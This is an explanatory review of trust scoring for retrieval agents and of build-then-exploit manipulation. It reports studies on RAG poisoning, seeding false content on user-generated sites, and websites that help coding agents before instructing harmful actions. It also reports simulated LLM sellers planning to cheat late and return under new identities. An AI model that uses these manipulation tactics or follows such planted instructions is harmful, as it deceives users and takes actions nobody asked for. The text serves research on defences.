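# How AI agents that retrieve information can learn which sources to trust without being exploited by patient manipulators

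## What is source trust, and how can it be exploited slowly?

Source trust is how much a reader believes a claim because of who made it, before checking the claim. It matters for retrieval agents, which are language models that search for documents and base their answers or actions on what they read, because they can verify only a small part of it. An agent can keep a record of each source's accuracy, then give more weight to sources that turned out right before and less to those that turned out wrong. Manipulators can exploit that record by making accurate claims until the agent trusts them, then lying where a lie does the most damage.

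### From retrieval to an agent that learns

The technique underneath is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, joined two components. A retriever turns the question, and each of 21 million short passages from Wikipedia, into vectors and picks the handful of passages that match the question best. A generator then writes the answer with those passages as extra input. In one version of the system, the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is roughly

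$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z),$$

where the sum runs over the retrieved passages $z$. The appeal is that people can inspect the library and swap it for a newer one without retraining the model. But the weight on each passage, $p(z \mid x)$, measures only how well the passage fits the question. Nothing in the formula depends on who wrote it. With Wikipedia as the only library this hardly mattered. On the open web it does, and Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, point out that a malicious source can exploit standard RAG just by writing a false document that closely matches the question.

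Newer systems search many times for one task. *QUEST* (2026) traces the step from search engines, which leave the reading to the user, through RAG to "deep research" agents, which split a question into parts, run their own searches and write a report with citations. Such agents increasingly share one cycle, according to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026): plan, retrieve, read, update, synthesize. The update in that cycle concerns the topic at hand. A learning retrieval agent also updates its view of the sources, and carries that view over to the next question. Its loop looks like this:

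1. The agent retrieves documents from several sources. A source is whatever the agent keeps a record on, such as a website, an author, an account or a database.
2. It weighs them. Each source has a trust score, which is the agent's estimate, from past behaviour, of how likely the source's next claim is to be true. The score helps to set the source's influence, meaning how far its claim moves the agent's answer.
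3. It answers the question, or acts.
4. It receives feedback, which is any later evidence that a claim was true or false.
5. It updates the trust score and starts again.

Working versions of the whole loop are still uncommon. Cairn, a shared reputation service for AI agents, comes close. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues describe it in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026). An agent looks up the reputation of a data source or tool before using it and submits a rating afterwards. In one integration, a small judge model writes the rating after reading an excerpt of the result, so the feedback is a model's opinion and can be wrong. Hwang and colleagues' system estimates reliability only once, before deployment, using truth discovery, which works out from agreement among sources which claims are true and which sources are reliable. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented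 Generation* (2026) ranks documents partly by the reliability of their source, but leaves learning from real feedback to future work.

Knowing how reliable each source is can help an agent a lot. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tested an agent memory that uses Bayes' rule to revise its beliefs as conflicting observations come in. When the memory treated every observation as equally reliable, it scored 67.1, worse than the 73.5 from simply keeping the latest value. When it was given each source's true reliability, it scored 100, against 74.3 for keeping the latest value and 48.2 for taking the most frequent one. A learning agent, however, has to estimate reliability from a record of behaviour that the source controls.

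### The simplest trust score

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a rule for online marketplaces that many later systems build on. Applied to claims, it reads:

trust score = (right + 1) / (right + wrong + 2)

The rule follows from assuming that a source has a fixed but unknown chance $p$ of making a true claim, and that every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely before any evidence. After $r$ right and $w$ wrong claims, the agent's beliefs about $p$ follow a beta distribution with parameters $r+1$ and $w+1$, and the score is the mean of that distribution. A source with no record gets 0.5, and one with seven right claims and one wrong claim gets 0.8. The agent needs to store only $r$ and $w$ for each source.

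The plain rule depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that a source's behaviour is steady, so that $p$ is the same at the two-hundredth claim as at the first. The second is that claims are interchangeable, so a correct statement of a museum's opening hours earns as much credit as a correct drug dose, although the stakes (how much harm a wrong answer would do) are very different. Jøsang and Ismail recognised both problems and proposed two additions to the plain rule. One is a forgetting factor, a number below 1 that multiplies old evidence at each step so that recent behaviour counts more. The other is a weight that makes feedback on valuable transactions count more than feedback on trivial ones.

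Consider a source that makes 200 correct claims and then starts to lie. The scores follow directly from the formula:

| Record | Trust score |
|---|---|
| 200 right, 0 wrong | 201/202 = 0.995 |
| 200 right, 10 wrong | 201/212 = 0.948 |
| 200 right, 200 wrong | 201/402 = 0.5 |
| 0 right, 10 wrong (a newcomer) | 1/12 = 0.083 |

After ten lies in a row, the agent still expects the old source's next claim to be true with a probability of about 95%. It would believe almost nothing from a newcomer that had told the same ten lies. The old source would have to tell 200 lies to fall to 0.5, the level of a complete stranger, because under this rule each earlier truth offsets one lie.

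The rule counts successes and errors but ignores their order, so a source that makes ten straight errors after 200 straight successes gets the same score, 0.948, as one that scatters ten honest mistakes among 210 claims. If the first source's behaviour were steady, the chance of that sequence would be less than one in 10<sup>16</sup>, so the sequence is overwhelming evidence that something has changed. The table's figures also favour the agent, because they assume that it finds out about every lie. If feedback exposes only one lie in ten, and the agent leaves the other nine uncounted, it takes 2,000 lies for the score to fall to 0.5.

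In simulations of another kind of system, a node that waited longer before cheating was also able to cheat more. *A Distributed Trust Diffusion Protocol for Ad Hoc Networks* (2009) simulated a network of computers that rate one another. One node, "Ulysses", behaved honestly up to a set moment and dishonestly afterwards. Under a protocol based on the Beta score, Ulysses completed 837 bad interactions when it turned dishonest after the network's 500,000th interaction, and 1,411 when it waited until the 900,000th.

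### The build-then-exploit attack

In a build-then-exploit attack, a source is accurate long enough to earn a high trust score, then uses that score to pass off false claims. The tactic is older than AI. Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned partly by rating each other and partly through honest sales. The buyer grew suspicious just before paying and the sale fell through, but the case shows why Jøsang and Ismail describe reputation as an asset that its owner can cash in.

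Researchers in several fields have described this attack under different names. *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* (Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru) calls participants who carry it out "traitors" and finds that systems are vulnerable to them if they rely only on long-term history without separating old actions from recent ones. *Trustworthy mobile edge caching* (2026) describes the on-off attack, a repeating version in which a server alternates between good and bad service to regain trust between rounds. For AI agents that write to a shared memory, *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) calls the attack a "sleeper agent" and rates it the hardest to detect of three ways to poison that memory.

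There is now direct evidence that this attack works on agents that read the web. In *The Long Con on the Web*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) built websites that first gave coding agents correct, checkable help with a task and then told them to do something harmful. The agents complied more often when they had received more help beforehand. The help and the harmful instruction came within a single task, so the experiment tests a much faster version of the attack. The set-up gave the agents no explicit trust score, which suggests that leaving out the score does not remove the problem, because the model forms something like trust anyway. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) provides similar evidence. It evaluated 40 open-weight models on dialogue from the social deduction game Werewolf, reports "uncritical credulity toward trusted speakers", and says this can be abused by earning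 trust and then injecting misleading content.

Other things can make a source feed an agent falsehoods, and they call for different responses. Most research on attacks against these systems concerns one-off retrieval poisoning, or planting false or manipulative documents where an agent will retrieve them. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) describes a page that poses as the work of an institution, and a set of seemingly different kinds of pages that all support the same false claim. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) studies an attacker who gets false content into an agent's memory in a single pass, without trial and error. None of these attackers needs a track record, so a trust score defends against them fairly well, at least where influence really depends on the score. An unknown page starts at 0.5 and has to compete with sources at 0.995. Manipulators turn to the build-then-exploit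 attack when that defence works.

Honest decline is harder to distinguish from manipulation. Chard and colleagues list some innocent ways online resources go bad: interfaces change, maintainers abandon tools, and figures become outdated. An agent that only counts errors cannot tell ten caused by neglect from ten deliberate lies. Neglect affects trivial and important answers alike, while a manipulator saves the lies for high-stakes questions, so the agent can see the difference only if it records the stakes. The remedies also differ, because a manipulator adapts to the agent's countermeasures and a neglected database does not.

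In a takeover, somebody buys or hacks a good source. To the agent, this can look just like a build-then-exploit attack, with a long honest record followed by lies. But the attacker never had to supply the 200 truths, so a defence that makes reputation slow and hard to earn may not deter a takeover at all.

### What the attacker can do, and what counts as a good defence

This section cautiously assumes that the attacker knows the scoring rule, since designers publish such rules and a patient source can work out the rest by watching how the agent reacts. Knowing the rule lets the attacker calculate how many lies it can tell without losing the agent's trust. If the agent relies on any source that scores above 0.9, the source with 200 truths can tell 21 lies and still score 201/223, or 0.901. After that, it can stay above 0.9 indefinitely by telling nine new truths before each further lie.

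The attacker also chooses when to lie and on which questions, a choice that tests often leave out. Chard and colleagues simulated "camouflage", in which an agent answers correctly a set number of times and then always wrongly. Their Beta score, which fades with time, caught 95% of such agents within the simulated period. That is a good result against a clumsy opponent, but the simulated agents were rating one another, with no retrieval involved. A manipulator who mixes a few lies into many true answers would leave much less evidence.

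Finally, the attacker may mount a Sybil attack, in which one party operates many identities that look independent and can use some to build reputation and others to exploit it. Hoffman and colleagues treat this as an ordinary capability of attackers on open systems, whereas Jøsang and Ismail exclude it by assuming that nobody can change identity. The attacker takes part like any other source, so it cannot edit the agent's stored scores, alter its model or rewrite other parties' documents.

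A defence against such an attacker has three aims. The first is to keep the total harm small. The harm from each lie is the stakes of the question multiplied by the influence of the false claim, and the total is the sum over all the source's lies. The second aim is to detect the attack after few lies. The third is to lose little honest information, because every measure that makes the agent more suspicious also makes it lose true claims from honest sources.

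A source can do serious harm even if it is detected quickly. If it lies once, on the most important question it will ever get, it may be caught within the hour and still have achieved its goal. Test results can also record detection without measuring the harm done beforehand. In Bhardwaj's sleeper test, an agent behaved normally for 100 operations and then began to write contradictory content. Its trust score fell to 0.249, below the default threshold of 0.3 at which the system blocks further writing. The system did detect the agent, but the final score doesn't measure how many false memories were stored before the block.

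The third aim conflicts with the other two. As Hoffman and colleagues explain, a system that reacts weakly to negative feedback lets bad behaviour continue, while one that reacts strongly punishes it quickly but exposes honest participants to false complaints. An agent that believed no source at all would be safe from lies but useless. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trust No Tool*, faced the same difficulty with software tools that behave well while an agent tries them out and turn harmful at the final action. Their measure starts at 100 and subtracts 2 points for each percent of malicious actions that the defence lets through and 1.5 points for each percent of normal actions that it rejects, with a floor of zero. Accepting everything and rejecting everything both score zero, while a defence that stops every attack but rejects a third of normal actions scores 50. Yan and colleagues treat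 how much worse it is to accept a malicious action than to reject a normal one as an assumption about deployment. For a retrieval agent, that weighting would have to change with the question, since believing a false drug dose does far more harm than doubting correct opening hours.

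## How do today's agents weigh sources, and how have they been misled?

Few agents keep trust scores yet. When retrieved documents disagree, the language model usually has to choose between them using cues in the retrieved material, such as the sources' names and how many documents make the same claim. Several experiments from 2026 measured how much these cues change a model's answer. The results help explain why planting false material for AI search has been fairly easy.

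### Names, popularity and repetition

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. They built 7,440 pairs of short tables. Both tables in a pair describe the same fictional person, building or event, and they disagree on one detail, such as a date of birth. Because everything was fictional, the models could not fall back on facts from their training. For each pair, Schuster and colleagues recorded the probability that the model gave to the answer in table A, first with no sources shown and then with each table credited to a different source. The source preference is the difference:

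$$SP = P(A \mid \text{sources shown}) - P(A \mid \text{no sources shown})$$

A positive value means that table A's source pulled the model harder than table B's did.

All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over a table labelled as having no source. When both tables had a source, the models overall ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The models also tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers.

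None of these sources had a track record. The newspapers' names combined fictional places with common American newspaper titles, so a respectable-sounding name, which a manipulator can get in an afternoon, was enough to gain influence.

Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a claim from a less credible source could overturn even this ranking and lead models to prefer that claim, although repetition adds no evidence. Extra training reduced this bias by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original source preferences. Without such training, an attacker could exploit the bias by repeating a claim from several accounts.

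Designers also can't count on a model to notice when it doesn't know the answer. When shown two equally plausible tables with no sources, most models picked one most of the time, even though they had no basis for choosing and could have selected "Can't be answered". Asking a model which sources it trusts doesn't reliably show which ones it will favor. Schuster and colleagues compared stated and actual preferences in 195 cases, each pairing one model with one contrast between sources. In 38 of them, the model's stated preference significantly contradicted the one it had shown in its answers.

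### Does a track record change what a model believes?

A source's name is at best a stand-in for its track record. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models the track record directly. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had already answered correctly, added a source's claim in favour of a plausible wrong option, and stated what percentage of earlier questions the source had got right. The higher the stated accuracy, the more often Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) switched from their correct answer to the source's wrong one.

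This response is partly reasonable, because a source that is nearly always right should be able to change an uncertain reader's mind. But a build-then-exploit attack depends on the same response, and here the source was wrong every time. Its track record was also only a sentence in the prompt, with no evidence to support it. Another comparison in the same study suggests that models pay limited attention to how a credential reaches them. An answer from a lookup tool was especially persuasive, and most models were swayed nearly as much when a user merely reported that the tool had given that answer.

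Making models harder to mislead also makes them harder to correct. In a test where half the suggested answers were correct, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, against 78% for Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the figures were 27% and 98%. Shapira and colleagues then added instructions not to defer to the user. These also lowered deference to reliable sources, and the two drops were closely correlated among the frontier models (0.87).

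A real agent would have to work out the accuracy figure from past behaviour. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small models do this. Each model saw five earlier questions with two peers' answers, then a new question with the peers' new answers. One peer was always right and the other always wrong. Zhou and colleagues trained the models to answer the new question correctly, then tested them on cases where the reliable peer gave the wrong answer and the unreliable peer gave the right one.

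The swap made little difference. On mathematics problems, with the peers' reasoning visible, Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 81.1%. On coding problems, Llama 3.2-3B's accuracy rose from 83.8% to 85.1%. The models evaluated the peers' arguments and hardly used the record, but they did depend on the peers. When both peers were wrong, Qwen's accuracy on the mathematics problems fell to 48.7%, and to 5.4% when the peers gave only their final answers.

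To address this, Zhou and colleagues split the work into two steps. The model first reads only the history and writes a profile of each peer. It then gets the new question, with the profiles in place of the history. Even without training, this raised Qwen 2.5-3B from 50.0% to 75.7% on coding problems when the peers gave only answers. With training, a 4-billion-parameter model outperformed a 30-billion-parameter model that had no access to the history.

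Agents that make better use of a peer's record are also more exposed to a faked one, at least until something else in the system signals that the record has stopped being a good guide. In the swapped test, a peer is right five times and then wrong, which makes it a small build-then-exploit attack. The original models survived it because they ignored the record. By Zhou and colleagues' own reasoning, a model that relied on history should do badly on it.

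In the Werewolf games in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, models seem to have stopped scrutinizing accusations once they trusted the accuser. Models rated their change in suspicion on a scale from −3 to +3. After an accusation by a player they trusted, their suspicion of the accused rose by an average of 0.94 if the accuser was honest and 0.96 if the accuser was secretly a wolf. Models with at least 30 billion parameters did resist accusations from wolves they already distrusted, with an average shift of −0.12.

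### Trusted partners get fewer checks

In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) measured trust by how much a model spent to avoid relying on another agent. Four agents played a series of escape games, and each knew the answer to one of four puzzles. An agent could spend a coin to check another puzzle. An agent that offered a wrong password died, and if nobody offered a password, a random agent died. Chen scripted one of the four agents to control when it made mistakes, then compared each model with a version of itself that remembered nothing from earlier games.

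With a teammate that was always right, four of the six models cut their checking by roughly 60% to 85%. Claude Opus 4.6 made 1.33 checks per game, down from 4.86, and GPT-5.1 made 0.42, down from 2.80. When the teammate was instead right for three games and then failed twice, Opus 4.6's checks rose only to 2.51 per game, still about half as many as it made without memory.

The spacing of the failures mattered more than their number. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at the culprit after two failures in a row, but only 24% after two failures far apart, about the same as after a single failure. A patient manipulator could therefore draw fewer checks by spacing out its failures.

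Models differed in whether they checked a failing teammate less if it had a good record. Late in the run, Opus 4.6 directed 39% of its checks at the teammate that had failed after three good games, and 55% at one that had failed from the start. GPT-5.1 showed the opposite pattern, with 92% and 82%, as if failing after a good record were worse than failing from the start. If a designer leaves trust decisions to the model, the policy will therefore depend on which model they use.

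These were teammates in a game, with no retrieval involved, but the drop in checking probably matters for retrieval agents too. An agent's own checks are one of the main ways it gets feedback, so if it checks a trusted source less, it will find fewer of that source's lies and the trust score will stay high for longer. Constant checking isn't a solution either, since Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly reduced its checks and 99% of its deaths came from the penalty for indecision.

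*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tests whether models check a fallible partner the right amount. In each of 324 scenarios, a model makes three decisions in a row about the partner, such as whether to rely on it, check it or help it. The prompt states how the partner behaves and what everything costs, so Chu and Huang could compute the choice with the lowest expected cost at each step. Across seven models, the share of correct decisions ranged from 80.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 99.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

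Six of the seven models bought checks they didn't need. Claude Sonnet 5 bought a check in 29 of the 32 scenarios where not checking was best. In total, the models bought 108 needless checks, and 61 of these would have been worthless even if they had been free, because no result could have improved the later decisions. Models, including Haiku 4.5, also skipped some checks that were worth paying for.

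Chu and Huang also gave models the exact probabilities that followed from the evidence, which is roughly what a perfect trust score would supply. This fixed some errors but caused new ones, so attaching a score to each document doesn't guarantee that the model will act on it properly. These partners failed at random, under rules that the model could read, and none of them was trying to deceive it.

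### Planting false documents

PoisonedRAG, an early and influential form of retrieval poisoning, adds a few false texts to the collection that a RAG system searches, so that the system gives the attacker's chosen answer to a chosen question. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) compared 13 attacks, including PoisonedRAG, and tested seven defences. They also varied the number of correct texts in the collection, which earlier tests had mostly not done.

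The table shows the share of questions on which the system returned the attacker's answer under PoisonedRAG and a later attack, CorruptRAG-AK. The medium and large versions of each collection contain additional correct texts.

| Question set | Attack | Original | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | PoisonedRAG | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| Natural Questions | CorruptRAG-AK | 88% | 50% | 20% |
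| HotpotQA | PoisonedRAG | 81% | 20% | 5% |
| HotpotQA | CorruptRAG-AK | 99% | 47% | 12% |
| MS-MARCO | PoisonedRAG | 81% | 30% | 8% |
| MS-MARCO | CorruptRAG-AK | 96% | 66% | 44% |

The added correct texts displace false ones from the search results and outweigh those that remain. Adding them worked better than most purpose-built defences. Methods for detecting poisoned texts had almost no effect on most attacks, and the best defences, which combine detection with changes to the prompt or system, prevented only part of the damage.

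Dilution protects popular questions best. An obscure question may have only one or two good documents, so an attacker who can choose the question will choose an obscure one. Agents also depend most on the reputation of a single source when they answer these questions.

The benchmark mostly concerns systems that answer short questions. Deep-research agents read far more, but a planted document can still mislead them. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) used 100 research tasks to test two open-source research frameworks, each with three language models, and Gemini Deep Research. For each task, they chose a false conclusion and generated documents that supported it, varying the apparent authority and style of the source. An average of 54.7% of reports adopted the false conclusion when a document was planted, compared with none when it wasn't.

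The false document's position in the search results hardly mattered. In the open-source systems, adoption was 66.2% when it was near the top and 64.5% when it was near the bottom. Adoption rose sharply, however, when the document arrived just before the agent wrote its report. The document's apparent authority and style also made a difference. Adding more false documents did not, which seems to conflict with Schuster and colleagues' result on repetition. One possible reason is that Schuster and colleagues always presented two conflicting claims, so repeating one could decide the outcome. Some of Zhu and colleagues' false conclusions concern methods or results that don't exist, and few real documents would contradict those.

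Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five language models with search access all judged it misleading. Those five included all three models that later ran the open-source research agents. These models could identify a falsehood when asked to check it, but they still adopted it when writing a report. Telling the agent to verify its evidence and having a second agent check the finished report each reduced the problem, but even together they did not eliminate it.

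An attacker can mislead an agent without saying anything false about the product it is promoting. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Deep Research Agents*, planted a made-up criterion for comparing products and let the agent apply it. Over 3,520 simulated research runs, this made the attacker's product the top recommendation in 16% to 28% of reports, while two more familiar kinds of attack had almost no effect on the same budget. This attack would be hard to catch with a trust score, because feedback seldom shows whether a criterion was true or false. Luo and colleagues' defence, which labels where each piece of information came from, kept the reports useful, but an attacker with several websites could get round it.

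### Borrowing the trust of a public website

All of these tests placed the false text within the agent's reach, but on the open web the attacker first has to get the agent to find it. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that attackers can do this easily by posting on pages that the public can add to, such as Reddit threads. They put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source research agents and recorded what the agents read. Between 17% and 23% of the addresses led to such pages, and the agents repeatedly retrieved the same few pages for different questions on a topic. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

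The researchers then simulated a small addition to one such page, without changing the real web. As few as 13 words could be enough to get what they promoted into the agents' reports. The agents retrieved the altered text in 57% to 76% of runs, and 38% to 51% of the reports from those runs named what it promoted. Multiplying the two ranges suggests that about 22% to 39% of all reports did so. When the agents read a full Reddit discussion, in which the planted text was at most 4% of the total, 30% to 53% of the reports from runs that retrieved it still named what it promoted. In a separate test with 460 questions about risky dietary supplements, a single altered page led agents to recommend a nonexistent compound 10% of the time.

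Blocking all pages of this type stopped the attack, but it also discarded about a fifth of what the agents read, and the reports got worse. Lighter filters, which checked the retrieved text or the finished report for anomalies, did not reliably detect the attack.

A trust score for each website would not have helped much here. The attacker had earned no trust of its own but benefited from the site's reputation, which many honest people had built. An agent that keeps one score for all of Reddit would rate the new comment as reliable as any other.

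Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to real products in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*. They asked ten AI search tools a fixed set of questions and collected 17,211 citations. Depending on the tool, the 20 most-cited websites received between 20.5% and 70.8% of the citations. The researchers then tried to open accounts on 22 publishing platforms and found that most were easy to join and published posts quickly.

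In April 2026, the researchers invented a concept that did not appear on the web and published articles about it on platforms that the tools already cited. Within seven days, eight of the ten tools, all but Qwen and DeepSeek, had cited the articles. Counting from each tool's first citation, 62.9% of answers about the concept cited one of the articles, and 32.2% repeated a distinctive phrase or number from them. Doubao repeated these details in 65.7% of its answers, while Perplexity cited the articles in 37.1% of its answers but repeated none of the details.

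An invented concept is the easiest case for a manipulator because no other sources compete with the planted ones. Liu and colleagues also published opinions on a subject that people already discuss. Only some tools ever cited those articles. Once they had, the citation rate was 18.8%, and the rate of repeating details from the articles was 3.5%. This result fits the benchmark's finding about dilution.

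The choice of platform mattered more than the number of posts. A self-hosted site went uncited for a week even after 40 posts, while articles on the favoured platforms appeared sooner than matching articles elsewhere. Vendors already sell this kind of posting. For $14, one vendor spread an invented research topic across five platforms in 28 minutes, and a search tool cited one of the vendor's posts within the hour.

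In 2024, researchers posted fake papers about an invented disease, "bixonimania". Within weeks, by mid-April, major chatbots were treating it as real, ThePrint reports, and Perplexity gave its prevalence as one in 90,000. One of the papers included an explicit statement that it was made up. Some scientists also cited the papers, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*.

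### When the source earns trust first

In nearly all of this work, the agent sees the false text once, from a source it has no history with. The main exception is the experiment by Xu and colleagues, in which a website helps a coding agent before misleading it. They built 56 simulated company systems and gave agents ordinary office tasks, such as settling travel expenses. While searching for guidance, an agent came across the attacker's site. The first five pages gave real help that the agent could confirm immediately, for instance when a connection test succeeded. On the sixth, the attacker told the agent to do something nobody had asked for, such as sending a letter in the company's name or deleting an archive.

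The agent could always finish the task without the harmful step. An attack counted as successful only if the server recorded the harmful change, regardless of what the agent reported. Each scenario allowed up to two attempts, and one success was enough, so the rates are somewhat higher than they would be for a single attempt. With all five helpful pages, the attack succeeded in 85.7% of scenarios against Codex (running GPT-5.5), 67.9% against ZCode (GLM-5.3-Flash) and 60.7% against QwenCode (Qwen3.7-Plus).

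To find out how much the helpful pages contributed, Xu and colleagues varied their number from zero to five for two of the agents. They did the same for two existing attacks: EIA, which adapts a harmful instruction to the surrounding page, and EVA, which refines one through trial and error.

| Harmful instruction | Codex, no help | Codex, five helps | ZCode, no help | ZCode, five helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
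| Xu and colleagues' own | 25.0% | 85.7% | 37.5% | 67.9% |
| EIA | 23.2% | 32.1% | 25.0% | 55.4% |
| EVA | 14.3% | 32.1% | 25.0% | 51.8% |

In all six pairs, the figure is higher with the help. Without it, Xu and colleagues' instruction worked about as well as EIA on Codex, so the help accounts for most of the instruction's advantage over EIA on that agent.

The attack also relied on persuasion in the harmful page, including a claim that official policy required the step. When Xu and colleagues removed that claim alone, the attack's success rate against Codex fell from 85.7% to 12.5%. Removing any other single persuasive element, such as the false deadline, cut it to 29% or less. The earlier help seems to make the agent receptive to a good pretext, but the attacker still has to supply one.

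It is less clear that the agents came to trust the site itself, because the experiment varied how much help they got but not which site gave it. After five steps that went smoothly, an agent may go on to the sixth regardless of who is giving the instructions. Separating the two explanations would require a test in which one website helps and a different one makes the harmful request. Models also differ in how easily they are misled. An older model, GLM-5.1, fell for the full attack in only 25.0% of scenarios, apparently because it did more checking of its own.

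Getting the agent to the site is feasible. Xu and colleagues put harmless versions of the help pages on the public web. ZCode, searching with Bing, found the right page in 46 of the 56 scenarios and used it in 43.

Xu and colleagues also found a defence that reduced the attack's success to zero for both agents tested, while still letting them complete every task. Before any sensitive action, the agent has to establish that the request came from the user or a system rule, that the task can't be completed without the action, and that a table of permissions allows it. They tested the defence against the original attack, so an attacker who redesigned it around these checks might do better. The larger limitation for retrieval agents is that the defence only protects actions. It relies on a list of actions that need permission, and a company can't write a similar list of the false claims an agent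 might repeat.

Yan and colleagues tested a similar trap with tools in 1,970 episodes. In each, an agent tries out a tool three times and then proposes a final action, which is harmful only if it meets a hidden condition. Simple rules and untrained language models judged these final actions badly. A model trained on both a summary of the tool's behaviour and the proposed action let through 4.2% of the harmful actions and rejected 5.0% of the normal ones. It scored 84.2 on the study's 100-point measure, but 56.9 on episodes unlike those in training. The benchmark tests whether a defender can spot the trap, but because the number of trials is fixed at three, it can't show whether a longer run of good behaviour makes the trap work better.

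AI agents can also be patient attackers. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulated an online market with language models as sellers and probed their plans. Without being told to exploit the reputation system, every seller planned to cheat near the end, when its reputation would no longer matter, and 63.4% showed an intention to return under a new identity. Only 23.2% showed signs of planning to build a reputation on cheap items and cheat on expensive ones, the strategy closest to saving lies for high-stakes questions. These figures measure intentions in a simulated market, not lies told to a retrieval agent.

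### What nobody has tested

Luo and colleagues reviewed 34 studies of attacks on deep-research and search agents and found none that ran a complete poisoning test on a commercial product. Liu and colleagues' field test partly fills that gap for AI search tools, but not for agents that write long reports.

The most important gap here is that no published experiment appears to follow a retrieval agent with stored trust scores over many separate questions while a source earns a good record and then exploits it. Xu and colleagues come closest, but their attack takes place within a single task, and its goal is a harmful action. Shapira and colleagues give the source a stated record instead of letting it build one. Chen lets a teammate build a record over several games, but the teammate's failures are scripted, so no adversary times them to do the most damage.

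A proper test would let the attacker choose the question and when to attack, give the agent late and incomplete feedback, and measure harm and lost honest information as well as detection. It would also include the same agent without trust scores for comparison. Zhou and colleagues' untreated models resisted a peer that turned bad largely because they ignored its history. No experiment has yet measured whether an agent that remembers its sources' past behavior would lose more to patient liars than it gains in dealing with other sources.

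## When does it pay a source to tell the truth first and lie later?

There is no long-run experiment on retrieval agents, so game theory is the best guide to what a patient manipulator would do. Since the 1980s, economists have modelled a sender who has information and a receiver who must decide whether to believe what the sender says. A manipulative sender lies when the gain from lying now is larger than what it could still gain later by staying credible. None of these models was built for retrieval agents, so how well they apply depends on whether their assumptions fit.

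### Friend or enemy?

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied a receiver who doesn't know whether the sender is a friend, who wants the receiver to decide well, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. An enemy can claim to be a friend, so the receiver can judge only by behaviour, which gives the enemy a reason to supply accurate information for a while. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, write that such partnerships last until someone exploits the trust that has built up.

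The game repeats four steps:

1. A question comes up, and some questions matter more than others. The sender knows the answer and the receiver doesn't.
2. The sender reports an answer, true or false.
3. The receiver acts, following the report more closely the more it trusts the sender.
4. The receiver learns the true answer and updates its belief about the sender.

In the simplest version, a friend never lies, so a single lie permanently exposes an enemy. The enemy can therefore deceive the receiver only once and has to choose when.

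*An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2020) describes how the Germans took control of the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network, during the Second World War and kept up its radio transmissions to Moscow. At first they sent accurate and important information, presumably so that Moscow would still believe the network when a false report mattered most.

### The cash-in condition

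An enemy should lie on the current question when

$$G > q\,(V_{\text{believed}} - V_{\text{exposed}}).$$

$G$ is what the enemy gains by lying on this question, which for a retrieval agent is roughly the stakes multiplied by the source's influence. $V_{\text{believed}}$ is what the enemy can expect to gain from later questions if the receiver still believes it, and $V_{\text{exposed}}$ is what it can expect to gain if the receiver no longer does. $q$ is the probability that the receiver discovers the lie, which is 1 in the game above. The right-hand side is how much future gain the enemy can expect to lose by lying now.

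Suppose an agent fully believes a source and asks it one question a day. Ninety-nine questions in 100 have stakes of 1, and the other has stakes of 100. A lie ends the relationship, and after each day there is also a 1% chance that it ends anyway, for instance because the agent's owner replaces it. If the source lies only when the stakes are 100, the value of being believed at the start of a day satisfies

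$$V = 0.01 \times 100 + 0.99 \times 0.99\,V,$$

so $V$ is about 50, and so is the price of a lie. The source answers every trivial question honestly, because lying would gain it only 1, and it lies on the first question with stakes of 100.

A long run of correct trivial answers is therefore almost no evidence of how a source will answer the question that matters, because a friend and an enemy answer trivial questions the same way. A source's expected loss from lying also depends on feedback. If the agent discovers only one lie in ten, that loss falls to about 9, and a question with stakes of 10 becomes worth lying about too.

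Even when the stakes don't rise, a source can gain by starting to lie once few interactions remain, because it has less future trust to lose. Salonen and Wiberg describe a case where a board fills a post for five terms and thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the candidate shares its aims. A candidate who doesn't share them still does what the board wants for three terms, does so with a probability of one half in the fourth, and follows his own preferences in the fifth. The language-model sellers in the simulated market described earlier had similar plans to cheat near the end.

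### A receiver who expects betrayal

The agent in the example above never suspects that the source is waiting for a chance to lie. Ettinger and Jehiel analysed a game in which the receiver does suspect this. The game has 20 rounds, and the fifth counts five times as much as any other. One sender in five is a friend who always tells the truth, and the rest are enemies.

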